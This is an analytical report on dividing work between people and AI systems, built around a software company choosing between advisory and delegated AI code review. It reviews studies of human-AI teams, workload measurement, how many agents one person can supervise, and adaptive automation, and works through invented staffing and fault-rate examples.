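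It is easier to show that, when everything works, people perform better with some automation than with none. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, participants correctly identified more targets with a system that acted once they consented, or with one that acted unless they vetoed it, than they did by hand. But a comparison with manual work is little help to a company choosing between two automated arrangements.

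### People working with current AI

Most of these experiments used automation that followed fixed rules. There is much more evidence on generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, but it concerns a slightly different question.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find, read and pool experiments in which people did a task with and without generative AI. Their October 2026 results cover 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people without it by a Hedges' g of 0.53, a medium-sized improvement. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

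In 171 of the comparisons, the experimenters also tested the AI alone. In these, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) had found the same pattern with mostly older kinds of AI. People and AI together did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two by 0.23. That analysis drew on 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to MIT Sloan's summary. The two analyses share hardly any studies, so their agreement is some evidence that the pattern is real.

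A trial that only compares engineers with and without the checker would not reveal the shortfall. In an invented example, the checker's advice raises the engineers' detection rate from 75 to 90 per cent, which looks like a success. But if the checker alone would catch 95 per cent, the engineers are dismissing some of its correct findings. The company should therefore also test the checker alone.

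Few experiments show where the loss occurs, but the bargaining experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) does. In it, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each person valued the colours differently, so a trade could benefit both sides. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from the same language model. An "advisor" suggested offers, a "coach" commented on the player's own offers, and a "delegate" made the offers itself. At each turn, players could use the help or ignore it.

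Only groups with the delegate gained significantly more than groups without AI. The model's proposals created more value than the players' own in all three games, but players with the advisor or the coach often changed or rejected them. Players still preferred the advisor, which 44 per cent liked best, compared with 19 per cent for the delegate.

This is probably the closest published comparison to the company's choice, and it favours delegation. However, Zhu and colleagues chose a model that outperformed human traders so that only the form of the help would vary, and the model didn't break down during the game. With a worse model, the players' habit of changing its offers might have protected them from its mistakes.

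Vaccaro and colleagues also found that people gained more from AI when it was stronger than they were, and that teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. The second finding supports dividing the work part by part, as interdependence analysis does. But experiments with a division of labour may have differed from the others in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas for future experiments. Results also varied widely, and the researchers attribute about 93 per cent of the variation to real differences between studies rather than chance. An average across essays, diagnoses and computer programs is therefore a poor forecast for any one of these tasks.

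*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Thoma and colleagues, 2025) argues that the pessimistic conclusion of the 2024 analysis comes from too little attention to human learning. This is plausible, since people cannot learn when to overrule the AI if they never find out which of its answers were wrong. The company could tell engineers each month which approved changes had turned out to be faulty.

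The people who worked without AI in the two meta-analyses' experiments had not spent months relying on it, so their scores don't show how the engineers would do when the checker goes down. The averages include cases in which the AI was wrong, but they don't show how badly people did in those cases. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) describes research by Jussupow and colleagues in which both novice doctors and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. The same review cites Shaw and Nave (2026), who found that people adopted an AI's suggestions with little scrutiny and grew more confident even after it had erred. They call this "cognitive surrender".

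A good average can hide a serious weakness of this kind. Suppose the checker marks 90 per cent of serious faults, and engineers catch 97 per cent of the marked faults but only 27 per cent of the unmarked ones. They would still catch 90 per cent overall (0.9 × 0.97 + 0.1 × 0.27), the example's figure for the advisory arrangement. These numbers are invented, but a company that knew only the overall figure could not rule them out.

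### Which arrangement misses fewer faults

All figures in this part are invented. The company tests both arrangements on changes with known faults and gets these results:

| | Advisory | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Serious faults caught, AI working | 90 per cent | 98 per cent |
| Serious faults caught, AI out of service | 75 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Misses on a day with AI (of 4 faults) | 0.4 | 0.08 |
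| Misses on a day without AI (of 4 faults) | 1.0 | 2.4 |

The checker works on 98 per cent of days, so the average number of misses per day is:

- Advisory: 0.98 × 0.4 + 0.02 × 1.0 = 0.41
- Delegated: 0.98 × 0.08 + 0.02 × 2.4 = 0.13

Delegation is much better if every missed fault does equal harm. In a year of 250 working days, the company would miss about 103 serious faults under the advisory arrangement and 32 under the delegated one. But 12 of those 32 would fall on the five days when the checker was down.

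Misses during an outage may cost more. The same breakdown might disable the tools for withdrawing a bad release, for example, or several faults on one day might overwhelm the people who repair them. Let a miss during an outage cost *k* times as much as an ordinary one. The two arrangements then cost the same when

0.392 + 0.02*k* = 0.0784 + 0.048*k*

which gives *k* = 0.3136 / 0.028, or about 11. The company should prefer delegation unless it thinks that a miss during an outage is more than about 11 times as costly as an ordinary one.

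The break-even point moves a good deal if one of the inputs is wrong:

| Change to one input | Break-even cost ratio |
|---|---|
| None | 11 |
| AI is out of service on 1 per cent of days | 23 |
| AI is out of service on 5 per cent of days | 4 |
| Advisory catches 95 per cent with AI working | 4 |
| Delegated catches 60 per cent without AI | 26 |
| Delegated catches 20 per cent without AI | 7 |

The company should be most careful about the 98 per cent figure. If the delegated arrangement caught less than about 91 per cent of faults with the AI working, it would miss more faults overall than the advisory one. Outages are so rare that, if all misses cost the same, delegation would still be the better choice even if its engineers caught nothing during them.

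The 40 per cent figure is more pessimistic than any result in the experiments on returning to manual work. Manzey and colleagues found no reliable loss of diagnostic accuracy after the aids were gone, and the students in Griffiths and colleagues' study were slower to deal with conflicts that the automation missed but did so about as often. If the delegated engineers also caught 75 per cent without the AI, no cost ratio would make the advisory arrangement better. But those students had used automation for only a few hours. Engineers who have delegated most of their reviews for a year may have lost skill as well as awareness, and these experiments can't show how much.

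The calculation also assumes that the company knows when the AI has failed. If the checker seemed to be working one day but approved every faulty change, the delegated arrangement would miss all 4 faults. Advisory engineers would miss 1 if they still caught 75 per cent. Delegation would lose its advantage once this happened on about 9 per cent of days, if every missed fault cost the same. The 75 per cent figure is probably too high, because engineers who see no marks may read less carefully than engineers who know that the checker is down. Failures on that scale would be hard to overlook for long, since customers would start reporting faults, but if the checker stopped recognising one rare and expensive type of fault, the failure could go unnoticed for months.

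The company could measure performance by inserting known faults into copies of old changes and having engineers review them under each arrangement, with and without the AI. About 40 faults per arrangement would be enough to detect a difference as large as 75 against 40 per cent, with the gap estimated at somewhere between 15 and 55 percentage points. Telling 98 from 90 per cent would take about 200 faults per arrangement and give a range of roughly 3 to 13 points. The test without AI has to use engineers who have already worked under delegation for some time, because a team that switched last week would still review changes almost as well as before.

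## Estimating workload

The detection rates in the example apply only if engineers have enough time for each change. If a review takes 20 minutes and the engineer has only 10, the engineer will skip something, and a test without time pressure won't reveal this. The company must therefore estimate how much time and attention each arrangement requires on ordinary days and during an outage.

### Questionnaires, second tasks and body signals

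The most widely used measure of workload is a questionnaire called the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX). After a task, people rate its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how hard they worked, how frustrated they felt and how well they think they did. Researchers usually combine the six ratings into one score, but many leave out some questions. Hudson and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Cognitive Load*, asked 40 clinicians only about mental demand, time pressure and effort. A total from these three ratings doesn't measure the same thing as a total from all six.

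A single rating after a shift can't distinguish a steady afternoon from two idle hours and a frantic twenty minutes. People also misjudge how much time a tool saves them. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, doctors tried an AI scribe, a program that listens to a consultation and drafts the notes. Most reported saving hours a week on records outside clinic time, but computer logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures cover slightly different work, but the logs came only from doctors who used the scribe a lot, who should have saved the most. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a trial in which experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped them up, although they took 19 per cent longer. That trial used the tools of early 2025, so the 19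 per cent is out of date, but the misjudgement is still a reason to be careful about relying on what people report.

Work can also feel easier without taking less time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Gong, Bang and Lee, 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two AI scribes or to their usual routine. Both scribes significantly lowered physicians' reported task load, but only one significantly reduced the time they spent on notes. The company should therefore record time spent and reported workload separately.

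Another method is to give people a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and count how much of it they complete. The more they complete, the less attention the main job is taking. De Winter, Happee and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload*, compared manual driving with two kinds of automation:

| | Workload rating (0 to 100) | Second tasks completed (manual = 100) |
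|---|---|---|
| Manual driving | 43.5 | 100 |
| Car controls its distance from the vehicle ahead | 38.6 | 112 |
| Car also steers | 22.7 | 261 |

The ratings come from 32 studies and the task counts from 12. Both measures rank the levels of automation in the same order, and both change much more once the car also steers. But a second task shows how much attention people can take away from the main job, which may be more than they should. Compared with manual drivers, drivers of automated cars knew less about the road around them when they were busy with something else, but could know more when they had a reason to watch it.

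Pupils widen and heartbeats become more evenly spaced when people think hard. Sensors can record these signals continuously and catch sudden peaks in workload. Some researchers use the signals to adjust the level of automation during the work. But pupils also respond to light, and the heart responds to movement and fear. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, cite laboratory work in which combined body signals indicated workload with better than 90 per cent accuracy, but this required eye trackers and sensors worn on the body. For submarine crews, they propose estimating workload from what the vessel already records, such as its depth and the number of ships nearby, though they have not yet tested this. A software company could similarly track how many changes are waiting for each engineer.

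### Work that automation adds

In the experiments covered by the 2014 meta-analysis, workload tended to be lower with more automation, but average workload can fall even when automation creates new work.

Some of this work is monitoring and checking. In one hospital study that Gong and colleagues review, an AI detector marked possible tumours on prostate scans. Average reading time rose from 15.7 to 23.1 minutes, and the radiologists' workload ratings did not fall. Gong and colleagues call the effort of comparing an AI's output with one's own judgement "verification burden". This effort is a plausible explanation for the extra minutes, but none of the 21 studies in their review measured it with a tested scale.

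People also have to prepare the work and explain it to the AI. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, imagine a robot that can work alone for a long time if its user first describes the surroundings in formal logic. Writing the description could easily take more effort than the robot saves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 38 per cent of programmers said they worked without an AI agent when guiding and correcting it would take more effort than doing the task themselves. One respondent complained, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions".

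The remaining work may also arrive in bursts, because an AI that handles the easy cases leaves people with the hard ones, which often share a cause, such as a large new release. Conklin and colleagues note that a submarine crew is busiest when it is near the surface among many other ships, which is also when an intrusion into its computers would do the most damage. A schedule based on the crew's average workload would fail then.

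Very low demand causes problems too. Attention drifts from a quiet display, as Bainbridge warned, and drivers with little to do tend to pick up other tasks. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, note that operators lose track of events through boredom as well as overload. They also cite several studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy more than 70 per cent of the time, but they give no matching lower limit. An engineer who spends 10 per cent of the day on reviews doesn't have the other 90 per cent in reserve, because they will probably be doing something else when a problem appears.

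### How many agents one person can supervise

Olsen and Goodrich also proposed a formula for the number of robots one person can operate, which they call the fan-out. It applies equally to AI agents:

number of agents = (time an agent runs alone ÷ time it then needs from the person) + 1

Suppose each agent runs alone for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. While one agent runs, a person has time to attend to four others, so one person can manage five agents (12 ÷ 3 + 1).

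In an unfamiliar situation, agents get stuck sooner and their problems take longer to understand. If each agent runs for 6 minutes and then needs 6 minutes of attention, the formula gives 6 ÷ 6 + 1, or two agents. A supervisor who still has five agents faces 30 minutes of work in every 12. They cannot keep up however hard they concentrate, even though they may have been coping comfortably an hour earlier.

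Some researchers write the formula differently. *FleetScape* (2026), which used it to choose the size of a drone fleet, divides the time from the start of one interaction to the start of the next by the length of an interaction. In the first example, that is 15 ÷ 3, which is also five. Adding one to this result would give one agent too many.

Five agents would take up all of the person's time. If performance suffers when more than 70 per cent of that time is taken up, the practical limit is three agents, since three would take up 60 per cent and four would take up 80 per cent.

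The formula also assumes that agents need help one at a time. In practice two may need it at once, and one has to wait. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) extrapolates from trials with one robot that a person helping ten would be busy 8.5 to 30.8 per cent of the time, depending on the task. It adds that these averages don't limit how many alerts can arrive at once or how long robots may wait.

The main delay may be the time an operator takes to notice a problem, rather than the time a machine spends in a queue. Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people each supervise four simulated military drones, using one of four versions of a planning aid. On average, drones waited 35 seconds because the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't noticed that anything was wrong.

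Cummings and Mitchell therefore add waiting time to attention time in the formula. If agents in the first example also waited 3 minutes on average, the estimate would fall from five to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1, or three. In their data, this correction lowered the estimates by 36 to 67 per cent. The smallest reduction came from the most automated version, in which the drones armed and fired by themselves unless the operator objected within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version, so the percentages are rough, but they suggest that the original formula's estimates are far too high.

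To reduce workload, one version of the aid highlighted upcoming busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them. But its users became so absorbed in improving the schedule that they overlooked drones that needed help.

Switching between agents also takes time, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Cummings and Mitchell could see from the cursor when an operator turned to a drone, but not when the operator had understood its situation, so they could not measure this time separately. Difficulty with switching came up repeatedly in interviews with 14 developers for *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026). One developer returned to an agent after working with another and could not remember or find the first agent's instructions. Developers also found agents stuck waiting for answers to their questions. The developers most commonly ran three agents at once.

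The time an agent runs alone depends partly on the person. Olsen and Goodrich observed that users stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end. They expected users who distrust a robot to step in much sooner. Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, separates how long a robot can manage by itself from how the person chooses to divide attention. In three experiments, this model was more accurate than older formulas, which overestimated how many robots people could handle. If a company buys a more capable agent, its staff may therefore not be able to supervise more agents unless they also learn when they can safely leave it alone.

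### Studies of people using AI at work

Health care has some of the best evidence, because researchers there have used established questionnaires. The review by Gong and colleagues covers 2,885 health professionals, and its findings on AI scribes are favourable. In the study by Hudson and colleagues, each clinician worked one session with an AI scribe and one without, in random order. The combined score for mental demand, time pressure and effort was 221 without the scribe and 118 with it, a drop of 47 per cent.

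Most of the scribe studies involved volunteers keen to try the software, and few followed them for more than three months. The results for burnout are also mixed. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* (Olson et al., 2025) found that the share of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 per cent after 30 days, but it had no comparison group. The study that measured a saving of 13.6 minutes a day found no significant change in burnout.

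AI that raises alerts can instead increase workload. In a children's emergency department, an AI system that warned of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, raised the average NASA-TLX score from 43 to 57. But in a simulation with 32 children's doctors, a different AI tool for helping with medical decisions roughly halved the mental demand they reported. A scribe likely reduces workload because it takes over a chore the doctor would have to do anyway, whereas an alert gives the doctor something extra to deal with. An AI checker in the advisory arrangement does some of both, since its marks speed up the search for faults but each mark needs a response.

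Studies of programmers have also found mixed effects, sometimes in the same person. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, and 83 per cent agreed that coding agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63 per cent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents reported both. They most often gave this rating to understanding and reviewing code they had not written (59 per cent). The respondents were volunteers, and the researchers wrote their own questions instead of using a tested scale, so the percentages may not hold for developers in general.

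Some of the reported savings may come from checking less. In the same survey, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line code review could not keep up with what agents produce, and 64 per cent often approved at least one type of agent action, such as running a risky command or reading a sensitive file, without looking closely. A falling workload score is an improvement only if people still do the checks the company relies on.

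Better tools can help people keep track of several agents. Long and colleagues built a program that plans which tasks can run side by side, records each agent's work and flags agents that need an answer. Sixteen developers each spent 20 minutes on a small project with the program and 20 minutes on another without it. With the program, they completed 63 per cent more tasks per minute and ran 3.25 agents at their busiest moment, compared with 2.31 without it. They also reported less effort in tracking agents and less switching, but did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting agents. The experiment left out code review, which developers in Wu and colleagues' survey found the most demanding activity, so the 63 per cent increase is little guide to how many agents a person could supervise if someone had to check all the code.

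People may also fill the time that AI saves with more work. Xingqi Maggie Ye and Aruna Ranganathan studied an American technology company of 200 people for eight months, using regular observation and more than 40 interviews. Ye told Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, that employees took on work that someone else would once have done, sent prompts during lunch and in the evening, and kept several AI tasks running at once. They often did so without being asked and enjoyed it at the time, but some later described feeling busier and less able to switch off. The study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it can't show how much of this AI caused.

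These results are compatible if AI makes individual tasks easier and people then do more of them. Clinicians in Olson and colleagues' study became more willing to say they could fit in extra urgent patients. Whether their total workload fell would depend on how many patients the clinic added. A company that wants its staff to have spare capacity has to keep it deliberately, because otherwise new work will probably use it up.

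### Staffing the review team

All figures in this part are invented. Under the advisory arrangement, engineers spend 12 minutes on each of the 200 daily changes. Under the delegated arrangement, they review only the 30 changes that the AI refers to them, which are harder and take 20 minutes each. During an outage, engineers have to review all 200 without help. The company expects this to take 18 minutes per change for engineers used to the advisory arrangement and 25 for those used to the delegated one, who know the recent code less well.

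The load is the number of minutes the reviews need, divided by the number of minutes the engineers have:

| | Advisory, ten engineers | Delegated, ten engineers | Delegated, four engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes available | 4,800 | 4,800 | 1,920 |
| Minutes needed, ordinary day | 200 × 12 = 2,400 | 30 × 20 = 600 | 600 |
| Load, ordinary day | 50 per cent | 12.5 per cent | 31 per cent |
| Minutes needed, outage | 200 × 18 = 3,600 | 200 × 25 = 5,000 | 5,000 |
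| Load, outage | 75 per cent | 104 per cent | 260 per cent |

On ordinary days, the ten delegated engineers each spend only an hour on reviews, so the team looks much too large. If a manager cut it to four, the load would still be a comfortable 31 per cent, and the daily figures would show no problem until the checker went down.

In an outage, the full team of ten could review 192 of the 200 changes, but a team of four could review only 76. If the other 124 can wait until the checker is back, the overload only causes a delay. If they can't, the engineers have to rush, spending less than 10 minutes on each change, or the company has to release most of the changes unread.

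Releasing the remaining changes unread would also affect the earlier comparison of missed faults. If faults are equally likely in every change, a team that reviews 76 changes and catches 40 per cent of the faults in them will catch only about 15 per cent of that day's faults. The advisory arrangement, with its ten engineers, would be the better choice if a miss during an outage did more than about 7 times as much harm as an ordinary one, down from 11 times in the earlier comparison.

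The company could instead start from the 70 per cent limit and work out how many engineers it needs:

| Engineers needed to stay within 70 per cent | Advisory | Delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 8 | 2 |
| Outage | 11 | 15 |

A company that delegates needs a quarter as many people on ordinary days as one that doesn't, but more during an outage. It would not employ 15 reviewers just to cover five days a year, so it has to plan for outages in some other way, such as postponing changes or borrowing staff.

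Daily totals also don't show when work arrives. If all 30 difficult changes arrive at four in the afternoon, ten engineers can clear them in an hour, but four need two and a half hours. The 12.5 per cent also excludes time spent monitoring the AI, reading its records or writing its instructions. The engineers will probably spend the rest of the day on other projects, which they would have to drop in an outage.

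The most doubtful input is the 25 minutes per change. At 20 minutes, ten delegated engineers would have a load of 83 per cent in an outage, and at 30 minutes they would have a load of 125 per cent. The company can replace this guess with a measurement by timing engineers when it tests them on old changes without the AI.

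## Deciding who can change the allocation, and when

The company could use flexible autonomy, keeping the advisory arrangement on ordinary days and delegating only when more changes arrive than ten engineers can read properly. It would first have to decide who changes the level of automation, what triggers the change, how long the new level lasts, how people find out about the change and how they can reverse it.

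### Who makes the change

In adaptable automation, the person changes the level of automation, as a driver does by switching on cruise control, or a programmer by letting an AI agent work without asking for approval. In adaptive automation, the system changes it, as a camera does when it fires the flash in dim light. A paper in Morrison's (1993) collection from a US Navy research programme, *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, describes two arrangements that fall in between. The system can recommend a change and leave the decision to the person, or it can make the change unless the person objects.

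A person who makes the change knows it is coming and can prepare for it. The National Academies committee cites work suggesting that adaptable automation can also increase trust and improve situation awareness. But people may be too busy to ask for help when they most need it. De Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, expect an overloaded operator to neglect the extra task of changing the allocation.

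Tired people may also neglect the option to hand a task to the computer. In one experiment in Morrison's collection, participants ran a simulated cockpit for 100 minutes and could at times let the computer take over the task of keeping a drifting marker on target. In the first period with this option, the people who made the largest errors in managing fuel used the automation most. By the second period, everyone was more tired, the average fuel error had risen from 522 to 1,178 gallons, and the people with the largest errors used the automation little.

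Few experiments compare adaptive and adaptable automation directly. Calhoun reviewed them in 2021 and found that adaptable automation generally led to lower workload and better performance, and that people preferred it. The National Academies committee that reports this review also repeats Calhoun's warning that the evidence is limited. Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, summarises experiments by Sauer and colleagues, who found no clear difference in performance on the main task when stress was low. Under high stress, people who controlled the level of automation managed the system more actively and felt more confident. These findings give a reason to prefer adaptable automation, but they don't show that people do the job better with it.

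People and computers are hard to compare fairly because they would switch at different times. Hilburn and colleagues, in a paper in Morrison's collection, dealt with this by having the computer copy the times people chose. In some sessions, participants chose when to automate the tracking task. In others, the computer automated it, after an on-screen warning, at the times another participant had chosen. In the preliminary results, performance was slightly worse with switching in both cases, but less so when participants were in control. Because the copied times were unrelated to how busy the participant working with the computer was, the experiment tests whether being in control helps, not whether a computer that detects overload would do better.

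Miller and colleagues recommended a mix of the two approaches in 2005, and later evidence gives little reason to disagree. If there are a few minutes to spare, the system can watch for the trigger and propose a change, and a person can decide whether to make it. A busy person then doesn't have to notice the need for a change, but still has to respond to the proposal. When there are only seconds to act, the system has to act without asking, as when a fighter aircraft pulls up by itself to avoid hitting the ground.

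### What triggers the change

The table gives an invented example of each main kind of trigger for the review team.

| Trigger | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An event | A release affects customers' bills, so engineers decide on every change in it | Someone has to foresee the event, and it may come when people are already overloaded |
| The clock | Engineers decide on every change themselves on Friday mornings | The switch happens whether or not anyone needs it |
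| Falling performance | The AI takes over simple changes when engineers start missing known faults | The help comes after the mistakes |
| Estimated workload | The AI takes over simple changes when many arrive in one hour | The estimate may be wrong |

Performance and workload are hard to measure during real work. De Greef and Arciszewski point out that many experimenters judge performance from an artificial second task, which nobody would add to a real control room. Body signals react with a delay and can indicate high workload when someone is coping well by trying harder, so the system would take work away from a person who didn't need help. De Greef and Arciszewski therefore prefer to combine several triggers.

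They also distinguish relieving an overloaded person from catching a single missed item. On a warship, a crew with plenty of time may still overlook one aircraft. If that aircraft comes within a set distance before anyone has identified it, the computer helps with it and leaves the rest to the crew. The software company could similarly alert a second engineer whenever a change has waited half a day, without altering the arrangement for the whole team.

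Another group of experiments in Morrison's collection compared a timed trigger with one based on performance. Eighteen people without pilot training did two tasks by hand while automation monitored a simulated engine, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. In the first 40 minutes they caught only about 35 per cent of these, whereas people who monitored the engine without automation in an earlier experiment had caught over 75 per cent of malfunctions.

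Everyone in one group then took over the monitoring for ten minutes. In another group, only people whose detection rate had fallen below a set standard did so. When the automation resumed, both groups caught about 60 per cent of the malfunctions it missed, roughly twice the rate of a group that had never switched. The benefit faded over the next half hour or so, but a second manual period restored it in a later experiment.

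The two triggers worked equally well, perhaps because almost everyone was performing badly enough to set off both. The experiment mainly shows that a short manual period can make people better at monitoring the automation afterwards. It does not show whether such periods also preserve skill.

Performance triggers, which switch on automation when a person is doing badly, may have drawbacks. According to Johnson, people in the experiments by Sauer and colleagues sometimes reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety with these triggers than when an event triggered the automation or they chose it themselves. An engineer might well take such a switch as a reprimand, and might then avoid difficult changes to keep a good score.

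### How long a level lasts, and how people find out

A badly chosen trigger can make the allocation switch back and forth even when work arrives at a steady rate. Suppose, using invented figures, that the company delegates whenever reviews take more than 70 per cent of the engineers' time and returns to the advisory arrangement when they take less. On a busy morning, 40 changes arrive each hour. Under the advisory arrangement, they take 480 of the team's 600 minutes, or 80 per cent, so the company delegates. The engineers now see only 6 of the 40 changes, at 20 minutes each, and the load drops to 20 per cent. The company returns to the advisory arrangement, the load goes back up to 80 per cent, and the cycle repeats all morning.

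A common remedy for flicker is to set a lower threshold for switching back, but here it would have to be below 20 per cent to work. A better trigger is one that the switch doesn't affect, such as the number of changes arriving per hour. The company can also set a minimum time for each level. Hilburn and colleagues kept automation on for two minutes each time. *The United States Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory Multi-Attribute Task Battery* (Vogl, McCurry and colleagues, 2024) describes flight-simulation software that can take a task from the operator and keep it for a set time or until performance recovers.

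Participants in Hilburn and colleagues' experiment switched between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes, and performance was worse in sessions with more switches. People who were struggling may have switched more often, so the switches may not have caused the worse performance. But after each switch, people have to work out what has changed and what they are now responsible for. For reviews that take 12 to 20 minutes each, a sensible minimum time between switches would be a few hours.

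People also need to know which level is in force and when it is about to change. Johnson warns that someone who doesn't expect a switch may fail to take over because they assume the automation is handling the problem. In one experiment Johnson describes, people began to distrust a system that switched modes too often or for no clear reason, and wondered whether it was faulty. A useful announcement of a switch also covers unfinished work. An engineer halfway through a change when delegation begins has to know whether to finish it. Otherwise, two reviewers may each leave it to the other.

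Overriding a switch should take one action, and the override has to suspend the trigger for a stated time. Otherwise, if an engineer turns delegation off while changes are still arriving quickly, the trigger could turn it on again a minute later.

### Calling a named routine

Changing the level of automation for each function separately takes effort. In Playbook delegation, the person instead calls a named routine, or "play", that the team has agreed on in advance, as a coach does in American football. A play sets the goal and the main steps. The person can add restrictions when calling it, and the machine can choose among the permitted methods while carrying it out.

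For example, the review team might have a play called "wording only". Under this play, the AI decides on changes that affect only the text customers see, passes all other changes to an engineer, and stops at five o'clock. An engineer can start the play by name and add an exception, such as "but not the contract pages". Using the name saves time, and because everyone knows what the play covers, colleagues also know which changes no engineer will read.

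The National Academies committee cites experiments in which plays reduced the workload of people directing uncrewed vehicles, including in some situations that were unpredictable or that the play was not designed for. It also warns that someone who starts a long sequence of steps with one command may follow events less closely, and so be less likely to notice that the play has stopped making sense. In 2022 nobody had yet combined plays with AI based on deep learning, the method behind current language models. A language model may interpret "wording only" differently from the engineers, so the company would have to test the play on old changes before using it.

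### How much switching helps

Kaber and Endsley (2004), in *The effects of level of automation and adaptive automation on human performance*, independently varied the level of automation and the share of time it was used. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, Kaber's 1996 dissertation, appears to describe the same experiment. Thirty people ran a control simulation while watching a gauge. The trials used five levels of automation for 0, 20, 40, 60 or 100 per cent of the time, and people worked by hand for the rest.

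The level of automation mainly affected situation awareness and performance on the main task, while the share of time it was on mainly affected workload and how well people watched the gauge. But the effects of level and time depended on each other. The level that gave the best performance overall was not the best when automation was on all the time, even though that share of time otherwise gave the best results. The company would therefore have to test the combinations of level and weekly hours it is considering, rather than choose each separately. Because the switches in this experiment followed a schedule, the results provide little evidence about whether a well-timed switch helps more than a badly timed one.

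Johnson's meta-analysis covers 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 in which the level of automation could change. The average improvements, in the same units as the Hedges' g figures for generative AI, were:

| Outcome | Improvement | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Handling failures and staying aware | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

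Johnson also reports a 0.40 improvement in trust and says the interval is wider, but gives no figures for it. Taken at face value, the results show a moderate reduction in workload and a smaller gain in performance.

There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average. This is unusual because an interval's width depends on the number and size of the studies that measured the outcome and how much they disagreed, which normally differ between outcomes. The paper does not list the 35 studies, so readers cannot recalculate the results. Johnson also reports that triggers based on the person's state worked best and those based on performance worst, but gives no figures for this comparison.

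The comparison also groups together all automation whose level could change, whether the system or the user changed it, and sets it against either fixed automation or manual work. Some of the benefit may therefore come from having automation at all. The result doesn't show whether the company should let the system or the engineers do the switching. It also doesn't show what would happen to the engineers' abilities over time, because none of the 35 studies measured long-term skill retention. Only two tested how well people worked by hand afterwards. One found no difference from fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline.

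### The Army study of handovers and explanations

Most advice on automation favours transparency, meaning that the system shows people what it is doing and why. Johnson, for example, recommends always displaying the current mode and preferably the reason for it. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) tested this advice together with who changes the allocation, and concluded that explanations can do harm.

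Twenty-four US Army aviators, averaging about 2,600 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a computer: responding to warning lights, following radio instructions, keeping a marker on target and managing fuel. The automation could take over any task, but performed each at only about 80 to 85 per cent. A model estimated the aviator's workload from the tasks under way. The system selected a task to automate when the estimate rose above an upper limit, and one to give back when it fell below a lower limit.

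Each aviator worked for ten minutes under each of four conditions: handover was either voluntary or forced, and came with or without explanations. In voluntary handover, a coloured switch indicated a suggested change and the aviator decided whether to make it. In forced handover, the system made the change and the aviator could neither refuse nor reverse it. When explanations were provided, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits, and let the aviator adjust some of the system's decisions. Otherwise, the aviator saw only the switches.

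Vogl and colleagues concluded that explanations raised workload, while voluntary handover improved situation awareness and trust. They recommend voluntary handover as the default, with explanations only during training, in quiet periods or on request. Their averages give a less tidy picture:

| | No explanation, forced | No explanation, voluntary | Explanation, forced | Explanation, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
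| Workload, as aviators rated it (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Efficiency at doing several tasks | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on warning lights (0 to 100) | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Awareness: what is happening (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Awareness: what it means (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Awareness: what comes next (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
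| Trust in the system's performance (1 to 7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The conclusion that explanations made the work harder rests on a statistical test that combined ten measures. The aviators' own ratings hardly differed with and without explanations. When Vogl and colleagues tested the measures one by one, only efficiency at doing several tasks and the score on warning lights differed reliably. They reversed the signs of these two scores so that a higher number would always mean more workload. The table above shows the scores in their original direction, and both are better with explanations. A higher score on the lights means a faster response, according to the 2024 paper on the software. Unless the published averages are mislabelled, they contradict that conclusion.

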